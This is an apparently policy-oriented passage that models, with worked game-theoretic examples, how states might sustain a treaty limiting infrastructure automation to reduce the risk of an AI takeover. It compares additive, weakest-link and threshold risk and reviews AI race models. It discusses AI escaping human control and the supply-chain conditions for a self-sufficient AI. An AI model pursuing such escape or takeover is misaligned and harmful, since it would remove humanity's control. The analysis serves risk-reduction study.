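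Nine is also the size of the stable coalition when states decide only once whether to sign. Barrett proved that the two approaches give the same limit if the cost of taking part does not depend on how many others do. Punishers hurt one another more as their group grows, so large groups forgive. Here too, the limit is higher when there is less to gain from cooperating. In a numerical example in the FAO study, based on Barrett's work, the limit rises from 67 countries to 102 while the gains fall by more than half.

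The FAO study says that the details of Barrett's example do not matter and that it could describe a fishery, where members would punish a country that caught too much by catching more themselves. Its final chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, looks at the punishments in actual treaties. In the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, four parties agreed to stop hunting seals at sea. If one of them broke the ban and they could not agree on a remedy, any party could give notice and the treaty would end nine months later. FAO considers this a strong incentive to comply, since all four would lose from open hunting. The notice period also gave them a chance to renegotiate. By contrast, an agreement on locust control in the Near East, with 14 members, would end only if fewer than three remained. FAO suggests that a harsher threat might not have been credible with so many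 members.

Members could also ask less of one another. In what Barrett calls a consensus treaty, every country joins but each does only as much as a credible punishment can enforce. By Fujita and Takashima's formula, 20 patient states could each carry out about a fifth of the restraint that the full automation limit requires. This would raise the world's total payoff by 137, compared with 315 for the nine-member treaty, though all 20 would share the benefit equally. Two regional treaties of nine members each would do better, and the model of signing and leaving also allows them. If only members in the defector's own region punished it, as Asheim and colleagues propose, all 18 could restrain themselves fully, and the requirement would still be 0.92.

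All these schemes assume that governments keep promises only when they fear a punishment. Abram and Antonia Chayes, who studied how countries comply with treaties, argued in 1995 that countries comply mostly because of a general norm of keeping agreements, and that treaty sanctions are rare and seldom effective. Others have replied that compliance is high because treaties require so little. Barrett answers in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that the norm covers only states that have signed, and that a state can give notice and withdraw, after which it has no obligation to comply. The model of signing and leaving assumed that members kept their word, and it still produced a treaty with only nine members.

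### Automation that states cannot easily undo

The eight-state scheme depends on states switching between people and machines from one period to the next. A port that has replaced its crane operators may have scrapped the cabs, and its crews will have found other jobs. Restaffing a chip plant could be even harder if, as Lee believes, much of the work relies on unwritten knowledge. A defector might sincerely agree to a year of restraint and still be unable to carry it out.

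The punishers would have the same problem in reverse, because they would have to install machines for one period and then remove them. Each gains only 1 by carrying out the punishment, so if installing and removing the machines cost more than 1, all eight would rather cancel it. The treaty could not solve this by choosing fewer punishers, because seven are too few to deter a violation.

Now suppose that a state that automates can never go back. After one defection, the other 19 states would keep to the treaty because they would still get 37 each, and the defector could expect to keep its 62 a year. The others might threaten that eight of them would also automate permanently. Each of the eight would then get 38, and so would the defector, which is slightly less than the 40 it had before defecting. But the 11 states still restrained would get only 13 each, and any of them could get 35 by automating.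 If two more left, bringing the treaty down to its stable size of nine, the eight punishers would get only 32 each, less than the 37 they would have had by doing nothing. The threat is therefore not credible if the eight can foresee this.

Fujita and Takashima report a model by Kratzsch and colleagues in which countries can reach a broad agreement more easily on gases that stay in the air for a long time than on short-lived ones, so durability does not always make cooperation harder. But a country in a climate model can stop emitting even while its old emissions remain, whereas a state that has automated a port would have to pay to replace the equipment before it could show restraint again.

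In Harstad's model, countries choose both how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. A country with plenty of green technology is less tempted to break its promise to cut emissions, but it is also less able to punish others by emitting more, because it has little reason to do so. When investment is cheap and important, and governments are too impatient to sustain the ideal treaty, the best one they can sustain may require them to invest less than they would like, so that each can still make a believable threat. If Harstad is right, an automation treaty that helped states buy good human-operated cranes would make defection less attractive, but would also make automation less useful as a punishment.

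He also finds that treaties may need to restrict investment in technology that makes pollution more profitable, such as drilling equipment. The equivalent here would be a ban on building terminals that states could convert to full automation in a few weeks. This would reduce the gain from a quick defection. It would also slow the eight punishers, but that may matter little because their threat has other problems.

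Even if conversion were free, this punishment would still reduce every state's safety benefit, from 40 to 24, while eight states automate. The punishers gain overall only because they take 12 each from the states that are still restrained. In the example, the lost safety returns when the punishment ends, but a takeover during that period could be permanent. A government that joined the treaty because it feared takeover would be reluctant to enforce it by making takeover more likely. The members would do better with a punishment that left their own limits in place.

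### Penalties on trade

Members could keep their own limits and restrict trade with states that automate. Barrett showed in a 1997 model that a credible threat of trade sanctions could sustain full cooperation if the treaty also had a minimum-participation clause. In 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His simulations suggested that a fairly low tariff could sustain a large club if it did not require very deep cuts in emissions.

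Suppose each member of an automation club imposes a penalty that lowers an outsider's payoff by 2. With a rivalry transfer of 1, an outsider that joins gives up 22, regardless of the club's size, but avoids the penalties. It therefore breaks even when the club has 11 members and gains by joining when there are 12 or more. Each new member then increases the total penalty on the remaining outsiders, so the club could grow to include all 20 states.

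A club of nine would not grow in this way, because its penalties would add up to only 18. As Barrett puts it, joining a treaty with trade sanctions resembles a coordination game, although the underlying problem is still a prisoners' dilemma. Each state wants to join if enough others do. The treaty should therefore either require 12 members to come into force or impose larger penalties. If each penalty were 2.5, nine members would be enough to bring in a tenth.

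These numbers leave out what the penalties do to the members. A tariff makes imports dearer for the country that imposes it, and outsiders may retaliate. But a penalty could also win back some of the trade that automated ports had taken. The threshold depends heavily on the balance between these effects:

| Net effect of penalising one outsider on each member | Smallest club that an outsider would not lose by joining |
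|---|---|
| Gains 1 | 3 |
| None | 11 |
| Loses 1 | 14 |
| Loses 2 | 15 |

In the first row, the penalty cancels the whole rivalry transfer and costs the member nothing, so members would impose it even if it deterred nobody. Barrett similarly argues that the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to countries outside it. When trade moves to outsiders, defection becomes more tempting, but members also have a reason to punish it. Ports that compete for the same ships might be in this position. A member could charge higher fees to ships that also call at automated terminals across the border, and its own terminals might win some of that business.

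If a penalty also hurts the members, each of them saves money by dropping it once an outsider has refused to join. A preliminary paper by Miller and Watson (2025), *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, models a fixed group of players that keeps renegotiating its agreement and tries to influence others who take no part in the negotiations. The group cannot influence them with rewards or punishments that reach beyond the next renegotiation, because it will then choose whatever suits it best. If it renegotiates in every period, it has to pay outsiders directly for good behaviour. If it renegotiates less often, it can promise more. An automation club might therefore gain from a rule that let it revise its tariffs only every few years, if members could be trusted to respect the rule.

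In Miller and Watson's example based on cutting emissions, outsiders make larger cuts than members and end up with lower payoffs, because the members pay them to do the extra work. This reverses one of the usual results. Each member keeps paying because it fears that the others would punish it later if it stopped. This may answer the worry that no one can hold a group of committed states to its promise to pay. But the members must be able to punish one another, and with a rivalry transfer of 1 they would have to pay 22 a period to each state they wanted to keep from automating.

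Retaliation would matter most if the outsider were large. In the example, every state has the same power to hurt the others. In practice, a small port state's tariff would hardly affect the United States or China, and either could do serious damage in return. A club that included both could put a lot of pressure on everyone else. If one of them stayed outside, many smaller states might be better off staying out too.

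Trade law is another obstacle. Barrett thought in 1999 that the Montreal Protocol's sanctions probably broke the principle of non-discrimination in world trade rules, although no country had complained. A tariff on all goods from non-members would discriminate much more broadly. A narrower tariff on goods made or shipped by automated facilities might be easier to defend but harder to calculate. Barrett argued that working out the emissions behind every traded product was virtually impossible. Customs officers would have just as much trouble tracing which ports, power stations and mines contributed to a washing machine and how many people worked in each. Advanced chips would be easier to trace because few plants make them.

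He also thought that penalties should fall only on free riders, not on countries that had no interest in the treaty. Some poor countries might want automated ports to lower the cost of their exports and worry little about the risk of takeover. Barrett's remedy is to combine penalties with payments that cover the cost of complying, which would make a club more expensive for its richer members.

### Withholding chips and machines

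Members could also refuse to sell outsiders what they need in order to automate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed similar restrictions in a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Countries in the treaty would deny others advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, ban imports of their AI services, and impose sanctions if necessary. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power. The proposal covers training AI systems rather than automating infrastructure, but an automation treaty could use the same controls.

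The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest circuits. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the treaty, hardly any other country could make comparable chips. The existing stock of a country outside the treaty would also shrink as chips broke down or became obsolete.

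Withholding inputs has an advantage over punishing by automation, because it lowers the common danger while it is in force. It also directly reduces the gain from defecting. If it halved the amount an outsider could automate, the outsider's gain in the 20-state example would fall from 22 to 11, and a club of six could outweigh that gain with penalties of 2 each.

Each supplier that refused to sell would lose revenue, however, and would be tempted to keep selling while others refused. This is less of a problem with only one or two suppliers, since neither could sell unnoticed or assume that its own sales made no difference. Robots and crane controls probably have more suppliers than the most advanced chips, and many machines in a port can run on ordinary chips. Supply restrictions that would cripple an AI company might therefore do little to stop a port from automating. They could also encourage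 those outside the treaty to build their own chip plants. MIRI says that China is already trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, though slowly.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to a state that pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered severe sanctions, but it kept the weapons. Sanctions may have deterred other countries from following it, but we can't judge that from this case alone. MIRI would support stronger measures against a country close to building superintelligence, including cyberattacks and eventually seizing or disabling its hardware. Attacking an automated port or power grid would be much harder to justify, because the system might be years from contributing to a takeover and millions of people could depend on it.

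Controls on chips would have the least effect on the states that make them. If the United States left the treaty, the other members could refuse to sell it lithography machines or memory chips, but it could refuse to share its chip designs in return, and both sides would lose a great deal. The threat of such losses might keep the main suppliers in the treaty if each depended on the others. The threat would weaken as any of them learned to make at home what it had been getting from the others.

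## Prisoners' dilemma or assurance game: how takeover risk adds up across states

In the 20-state example, punishments were necessary because a state's own restraint added at most 2 to its safety, while automating was worth much more. The safety gained from restraint was the same no matter how many other states had automated. But a takeover might require only one fully automated country, or it might require several. Either way, the value of restraint would depend on what other states did, and in some cases no state would want to defect.

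### The same total risk, added up in three ways

Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover would cause each state a loss of 200, and that it becomes 20 percentage points more likely if all 20 states automate. Automation by all 20 then adds 40 to each state's expected loss, which matches the safety benefit of full restraint in the earlier version of the example.

Before counting the risk of takeover, and with a rivalry transfer of 1, automating is worth 24 to a state whatever the others do. Of this, 5 comes from automation itself and 19 from rivalry. Since a takeover costs 200, a state will restrain itself only if its own restraint lowers the risk by more than 12 percentage points.

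Additive risk grows by one point with each state that automates. Weakest-link risk appears in full as soon as one state automates. Threshold risk appears in full once a certain number of states, here five, have automated. The table shows how much a state saves by restraining itself in each case. For comparison, it gives up 24 by doing so.

| Other states already automating | Additive risk | Weakest-link risk | Threshold at the fifth state |
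|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If risk is additive, the saving is always 2, so every state automates. This is the prisoners' dilemma from the earlier sections, where a state gains 22 by defecting.

With weakest-link risk, a state that automates while the other 19 hold back loses 40 and gains 24, so it has no reason to defect. If any other state has already automated, restraint saves nothing and the state does better to automate too. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, full restraint, which is worth 40 to each state, and full automation, which is worth 5. The classic example of a weakest-link problem is a set of dykes, where the lowest one determines how well everyone is protected. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, also list the control of epidemics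 and money laundering.

In the threshold case, four states can automate without causing any risk. Each of them gets 61, while the 16 restrained states get 36. A fifth state would lose 16 by automating, so it stays out. Every state would like to be one of the four, which makes this a game of chicken. If several states moved at once and six automated, none of the six could remove the risk by returning to restraint alone, and the other 14 would each gain 24 by automating too. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses a similar threshold to model cooperation on AI safety.

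### How bad a takeover would have to be

The game also depends on the size of the loss. If the risk still totals 20 points and only the loss changes, the 20-state example gives these results:

| Loss to each state from a takeover | Additive risk | Weakest-link risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | All are better off automating | All are better off automating |
| 25 to 120 | Prisoners' dilemma | Prisoners' dilemma |
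| 120 to 2,400 | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game |
| Over 2,400 | Each state restrains itself anyway | Assurance game |

A loss of 2,400 is 480 times the direct gain from automation. A government that expected a takeover to kill all its citizens might well put the loss higher, and if risk were additive it would then need no treaty. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) makes a similar point about the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that the expected loss from climate change could be unlimited. If Weitzman were right, every country should want to cut its emissions as far as it could, whether or not others did.

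Under weakest-link risk, by contrast, full automation remains an equilibrium however terrible a takeover would be, because a state cannot reduce a danger that another state has already created in full. The assurance game is therefore easier to solve than the prisoners' dilemma when losses are moderate, but additive risk is easier to deal with when losses are extreme.

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer found the same pattern in a two-player game about whether to let AI systems design their own successors. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares weakest-link risk to two neighbours who enjoy candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is going to light candles regardless, the other can't save the house by abstaining. Conitzer thinks the truth about AI is probably somewhere between weakest-link and additive risk. In the 20-state example,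 full restraint would still be an equilibrium in such a mixture if the first state to automate added more than 12 of the 20 points. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) also deals with an intermediate case, the weaker-link good, in which the smallest effort counts most but the others count too. It shows that self-enforcing arrangements can make everyone better off in that case.

### One industrial base or a long supply chain

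Takeover risk would be well described as weakest-link if one country could build a complete industrial base for self-sufficient AI within its own borders, because restraint by other countries would not stop it from doing so.

Lee's view of the economy suggests a higher threshold. In his debate with Cotra, he points out that if production needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots there can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. He doubts that an AI could gather all the workers it needed in one area, and by the same reasoning it would be difficult to gather the whole supply chain in one country.

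At the extreme, each of the 20 states might control a link that nobody else could replace. Takeover risk would then appear only when the last state automated. The other 19 could automate safely and get 46 each, while the last would get 21 by not automating and 5 by automating. It would therefore not automate, which would protect everyone. Economists call this a best-shot problem, because the greatest single effort determines how safe everyone is. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, argue that free riding should be greatest in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link ones.

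Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks at around the same time, much as AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. A country with enough of these robots could open its own mines and build its own chip plants. She also expects commercial pressure to push production in this direction, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said that plans to bring chip production back to the United States always run into a shortage of trained workers. Robots that could do the work would remove that shortage.

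The long supply chain seems the better description of the world today, but automation could shorten it. Suppose a takeover now requires five automated states, and four states automate without doing any harm. Robots then improve until one automated state is enough. The full risk appears even though no other state has defected, and the 16 states that held back no longer have a reason to. No one would be safer unless all four automated states returned to human workers. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into the bad equilibrium of his candle game in much the same way. If both neighbours have always lit tiny candles, they may keep lighting candles out of habit when the shops start selling only large ones.

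The total risk of AI takeover depends on how many countries automate and on whether their risks are independent. If AI had an independent 1.1% chance of escaping human control in each of 20 countries, the risks would roughly add up, to about 20% in total. But if every country bought its AI from the same few companies, a hidden flaw might affect all of them or none, and one automated country would be almost as dangerous as 20. This is Conitzer's extreme case, in which AI that improves itself either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which.

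Countries also differ in what they could build. If only three of the 20 could house a complete industrial base, a treaty among those three might be enough. With the other 17 automating, each of the three would get 23 by staying restrained and 7 by defecting, so the treaty would enforce itself. The three might resent that the outsiders would get 48 each, but this would not give them a reason to leave.

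### When the dilemma returns

The assurance game above assumes that an automation limit prevents the whole 20-point increase in risk. The limit may prevent less than that, because AI systems might take over while still relying on human workers.

If half of the 20 points of risk would arise even without automated infrastructure, restraint would save a state at most 20. Automating would still be worth 24, so every state would automate, and the game would again be a prisoners' dilemma. The break-even point is 24/40, or 60%. If less than 60% of the weakest-link risk passes through infrastructure, no state wants to keep the limit, even when it is sure that all the others will. Above 60%, a state will keep the limit only if it trusts the others enough to do the same.

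This condition is hard to meet, and nobody has estimated how much of the takeover risk depends on automated infrastructure. The share is probably higher for sudden extinction than for a takeover that leaves its workers alive, so a government that worried mainly about the latter would see little reason to keep to the limit.

If rivalry were weaker, a smaller share of the risk would have to pass through infrastructure for restraint to be the better choice. With no rivalry transfer, automating is worth only 5, and an eighth of the risk is enough. Fierce competition between ports for the same ships therefore makes the assurance game harder to sustain, although in the additive version rivalry increased the number of signatories from three to nine.

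### Not knowing where the threshold lies

Barrett's 2013 paper finds another way an assurance game can turn into a prisoners' dilemma. In his model, each country chooses how far to cut its emissions, and a catastrophe strikes if the total cut falls short of a threshold. If countries know the threshold and the catastrophe is bad enough, each does its share, because cutting slightly less would bring the catastrophe on itself as well as everyone else. A treaty then only has to set each country's share.

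He works through an example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units. The countries would be better off avoiding the catastrophe if it would cost each of them at least 50, but no country has a reason to keep doing its share unless the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5. When the cost falls between those two figures, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma, and in this example no self-enforcing treaty avoids the catastrophe.

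Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610. It still makes sense for all the countries to rule out the catastrophe together if each would lose 55 from it. But the loss has to reach 8,703 before they can do so simply by coordinating, because a country that cuts slightly less saves money and now makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely, rather than certain.

The same thing happens in the 20-state example. Suppose states know that some number of automated countries would create the full 20 points of risk, but consider every number from 1 to 20 equally likely. Each additional country then has a one-in-20 chance of bringing the total to that number, so it adds one point of risk on average, just as in the additive case. Even a little doubt about the threshold can lead every state to automate. If the states thought it equally likely to be one country or two, restraint would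 save each of them at most 20, so they would all automate.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. In Barrett's model, countries care only about the average loss, so they treat an equal chance of losing 100 or 300 the same as a certain loss of 200. For an automation treaty, finding out how many automated countries a takeover would require may therefore be more useful than arguing about exactly how bad it would be.

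The map of the AI supply chain that Cotra wants could therefore help a treaty as well as forecasters. If it showed that a single country could support AI, each government would know that its own defection was enough to endanger it. But the map might instead show that four countries could automate safely, which would start a race to be among the four. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine set to go off at a stated level of greenhouse gases would solve the climate problem, but his serious advice is to look for ways to promote cooperation that don't depend on a threshold.

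### The least worried state

In the example, every state fears takeover equally, which makes weakest-link problems look easier than they are. Caparrós and Finus study a model in which countries choose how much effort to make and everyone's protection depends on the smallest effort. No country wants to exceed that smallest effort, because doing so would add no protection. If the countries are identical, they want the same level of effort and can reach it without a treaty, provided they settle on the best of the possible equilibria.

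If the countries differ, the one that cares least sets the level for all of them. A coalition could raise the level only by including that country, which would then be better off leaving. Caparrós and Finus prove that without payments between countries, every coalition that would improve on having no treaty is unstable. With payments, at least one such coalition is stable, and sometimes it includes every country.

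An automation limit could be set at many levels, from requiring human crane operators in cabs to requiring only a few people watching screens. If one government allowed remote-controlled cranes and its ports were the weakest link, the others would gain no safety by keeping operators in cabs. They would have a reason to relax their rules to match the most permissive state's.

Payments to that state could be small. Suppose one of the 20 states sees no danger of takeover. It gets 0 under full restraint and could get 24 by automating while the others kept to the limit. The other 19 get 40 each if every state restrains itself and 5 each if every state automates, so they could easily afford to pay it slightly more than 24, or about 1.3 each. In the additive version, restraining one more state benefits the others far less, and no single state can ruin the treaty.

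### Who must sign before anyone is bound

Almost all environmental treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that would like to free-ride accept such a rule. In their model, countries first choose the minimum, then decide whether to sign, then choose their policies. They find that countries do choose a minimum that makes a difference, and that it sustains a coalition of some but not all of them.

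In the additive version of the 20-state example, each state's expected payoff is 20.75 with a nine-member treaty and 5 without a treaty, before the states know who will sign. A higher minimum membership would raise the expected payoff but would not be credible.

In the assurance game, a clause that brings the treaty into force only if all 20 states sign is credible. If one state refused to sign and automated, the other 19 would get −1 each by keeping to the limit and 5 each by automating, so they would abandon the limit. The clause also makes signing safe. A state that signs is bound only if everyone else signs, in which case it gets 40. If any state refuses, the signatories are free to automate and are no worse off than if they had never signed. A government can therefore sign without trusting the others to sign, although it still has to trust them to comply afterwards.

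Compliance would depend mainly on good information about what other states were doing. If a government believed that another state had automated, its best response would be to automate too, so a false report could start a rush to automate. The treaty should therefore give inspectors time to check an accusation before releasing the other members from the limit. A few months might be enough, if governments could wait that long.

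The clause gives the last state to sign a lot of power. If it refused, the other 19 states would lose 35 each, or 665 in total, so it could demand a large payment for its signature. The demand is partly a bluff if the state fears takeover as much as the others do, since it would lose 35 too. But a state with no fear of takeover gets 5 if the treaty fails and 0 if it succeeds, so it would refuse unless the others paid it. The others can't observe what a government privately believes. If they pay sceptical governments, other governments have a reason to claim to be sceptical, and every state has a reason to wait and sign last.

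Hold-outs have less bargaining power in the additive version. If the treaty needs nine members and one candidate asks for too much, the other eight can turn to any of the remaining 11 states. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that a larger number of countries may improve the chances of a climate treaty with a minimum number of ratifications. But when every signature is essential, adding countries makes a treaty less likely. If each of 20 governments had an independent 95% chance of signing, the chance that all of them would sign would be 36%.

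A treaty could weaken the last hold-out's bargaining position by fixing any payments before the first state signs. It could also bring in trade penalties after, for example, 12 signatures, and the automation limit only after all 20. If the last state doesn't fear takeover, it gains 5 by blocking the treaty, so penalties that reduced its payoff by more than 5 in total would be enough to change its mind. Delay would still be a problem, because until the last state signed, the others could keep installing automated equipment that might be hard to remove later.

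The clause could also require particular states to sign, rather than a set number. This would suit a world in which only three countries could house a complete industrial base. The treaty could take effect without the other 17, but any of the three could block it by refusing to join.

### Competing to stay outside

If a treaty leaves some countries out, its members may keep trying to become outsiders. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) models countries that can abandon a treaty at any time and negotiate a new one. Because the next treaty's members aren't fixed in advance, a member of a weak treaty may prefer to reopen talks in the hope of being an outsider next time. In the additive example, a member of the nine-state treaty gets 7, but would get 20.75 on average if new talks chose the nine members at random.

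Karp and Sakamoto find that countries can eventually reach a larger treaty that lasts if they are patient and think success is possible but difficult. If they are too hopeful, members will leave even a good treaty because they expect to free-ride on the next one. If they are too pessimistic, they won't give up a mediocre treaty to try for a better one. But countries in this model can switch between being members and outsiders from one treaty to the next, while a state that has automated its ports may be unable to switch back, so the first states to leave an automation treaty might keep the outsiders' advantage permanently.

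In the assurance game no state has a motive to stay outside the treaty, because no state does well there. In the threshold game that motive is strong, and the treaty has to specify which four states may automate. It could license four and share the proceeds among all 20 states, which would give each a payoff of 41, compared with 40 under full restraint.

Barrett describes how the members of such a treaty could deal with a state that refused to join. He imagines six players with €40 each, who must contribute €120 between them or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. Under a treaty, each contributes €20 and keeps €20. If one player leaves, the other five contribute €84 in total. The player who left can then do no better than contribute the missing €36 and keep €4.

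In the threshold game, a treaty with 19 members could reserve all four licences for them. The outsider would then get a payoff of 36 if it restrained itself and 20 if it became the fifth state to automate, so it would restrain itself and wish it had joined. This works only if the members use their licences first. If the outsider automated before they did, it would get 61, and the members could safely use only three licences.

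The members might prefer to issue no licences and keep the four places as a safety margin. That would reduce the world's total payoff only from 820 to 800, and would protect everyone if the threshold were lower than they thought. But any state could then gain 24 by automating, without increasing the risk it expected to face, so the treaty would again need punishments.

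## What models of AI races add

Several researchers have modelled a similar choice in the race to build advanced AI, where each state can hurry or be careful. Most of their models have two players, usually standing for the United States and China, and a single prize. The race is a prisoners' dilemma if the prize is large compared with the danger, and an assurance game if the prize is comparatively small. The models differ on how much danger it takes to turn the prisoners' dilemma into an assurance game, and on whether a state would ever hold back alone.

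### When the prize outweighs the danger

The simplest model comes from RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. One of the two is certain to get there first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model has four inputs:

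- *A* is the value of getting AGI first
- *B* is the value of coming second and adopting what the other country developed
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates, which is less than one-half
- *c* is the cost to each country of the added danger, which appears in full if either of them accelerates

If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. The race is therefore a prisoners' dilemma if

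(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if *c* is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then improves a country's prospects by 0.2 × 60 = 12. If *c* is 10, the country gets 72 by accelerating alone and 70 by staying at the baseline, so both accelerate and end up with 60 each. If *c* is 15, accelerating alone brings only 67, and a country that trusts its rival stays at the baseline.

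If the rival has accelerated, the danger already exists, and the country gains 12 by accelerating too. Because one accelerating country is enough to create the full danger (a weakest-link risk), a full race remains an equilibrium however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

In this model somebody develops AGI even if both countries are careful. The calculation is simpler if restraint means that nobody builds it. Suppose a state that builds alone is sure to win the race, but has some chance of causing a catastrophe instead of enjoying its victory. It does better to hold back, provided its rival does, if

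chance of catastrophe > value of winning / (value of winning + harm from catastrophe)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game switches from a prisoners' dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%. That threshold is 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad.

The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this condition, because nobody loses if nobody builds. That harm matters only to a state that expects its rival to build, and such a state would build too. People who argue that a pause is impossible because losing to a rival would be terrible may therefore be describing a reason for distrust rather than a prisoners' dilemma. An automation limit is more like this second case than like RAND's, since no state would automate if all of them kept to the limit.

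### Gains that come before the danger

A port operator doesn't have to wait for AGI to profit from automated cranes. A second version of the RAND model includes such early gains, which makes it the closest of the race models to the problem of infrastructure. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries then collect an interim return and play on. The return is *C* to each country if both stay at the baseline, and *F* to a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

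*c* − (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > (*F* − *C*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The last term, *p* / (1 − *p*), is the average number of rounds in which countries collect interim returns, which is nine if *p* is 0.9. The left side is the overall loss a country takes when AGI arrives if it has accelerated, and the right side is what it gains from accelerating before then.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that a long wait for AGI makes cooperation easier, as long as developing it carefully also brings greater benefits in the meantime. For infrastructure, a long wait seems more likely to make cooperation harder. States would need a treaty only if they gained more by automating than by holding back, and each year of waiting would then add to the gain from defecting.

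The effect is large in the weakest-link version of the 20-state example. Suppose there is no prize for being first, and each state bears the expected loss of 40 only once, when AI capable of a takeover arrives. Until then, a state that automates alone collects 24 a year. If all 20 automate, each collects 5 a year.

| Average wait for AI capable of a takeover | Result |
|---|---|
| Under 1.7 years | Assurance game |
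| 1.7 to 8 years | Prisoners' dilemma |
| Over 8 years | All are better off automating |

With an average wait of ten years, each state would have to lose 1,200 instead of 200 in a takeover for the game to be an assurance game. Ordinary discounting doesn't change these boundaries, because the danger in the model is equally likely every year.

A government that shared Lee's median forecast of 50 years for self-sufficient AI would see no point in a limit now, unless it thought a takeover would be far worse than in the example. A government that shared Cotra's forecast would be near the eight-year boundary. States that agreed on how bad a takeover would be could therefore still fail to agree on a limit because their forecasts differed.

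The RAND researchers also let countries respond to each other. Two countries agree to stay at the baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. When the wait is long, this threat can sustain cooperation if mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than a mutual race. The 20-state example fails this condition, because before any takeover the states earn 5 a year more if they all automate. The threat still helps a little, extending the longest wait at which restraint is an equilibrium from 1.7 years to just under five, if states would carry it out instead of agreeing to return to restraint.

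States would have to agree to the limit before they installed the equipment, when the danger would seem remote and the annual gains immediate. In the RAND model, they could automate now and adopt the limit when dangerous AI is close, because a country that returns to the baseline before AGI arrives avoids the danger, whatever it did earlier. But the robots already installed in ports and chip plants would still be there when the limit took effect.

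### How much danger makes a state hold back alone

In the RAND model, no country holds back if it expects its rival to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

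In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be disastrous for both states. A pausing state that wins runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Technological uncertainty is measured by *σ*. When *σ* is small, the state with even a slight lead in capability nearly always wins.

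If two equal states have *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, each wins half the time when both pause or both race. If only one races, it wins about 82% of the time. A state therefore prefers to pause only if a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the value of a safe win.

If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 to the state and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × cost of catastrophe), so pausing is better once that cost exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses gives up most of its chance of a safe win and makes the outcome safe only in the 18% of cases in which it still wins. This lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%, so pausing is better only if the cost of catastrophe exceeds about 8.9.

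For equal states, these two thresholds separate three of what the paper calls strategic worlds. Below 1.6, both race, which it calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and the paper calls this Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, in a world called Safe Harmony. The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs, as the paper's formulas show for the three settings that it maps:

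| Setting, for two equal states | Racing is the only equilibrium below | Both pause without needing trust above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

More uncertainty makes restraint easier because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Restraint is also easier when winning brings a smaller advantage.

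The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same strategy, with the other inputs as in the first row. At costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard knows this. Unequal states can therefore reach a stable pause at a lower cost than equal states would need, although at moderate costs the leader risks being overtaken.

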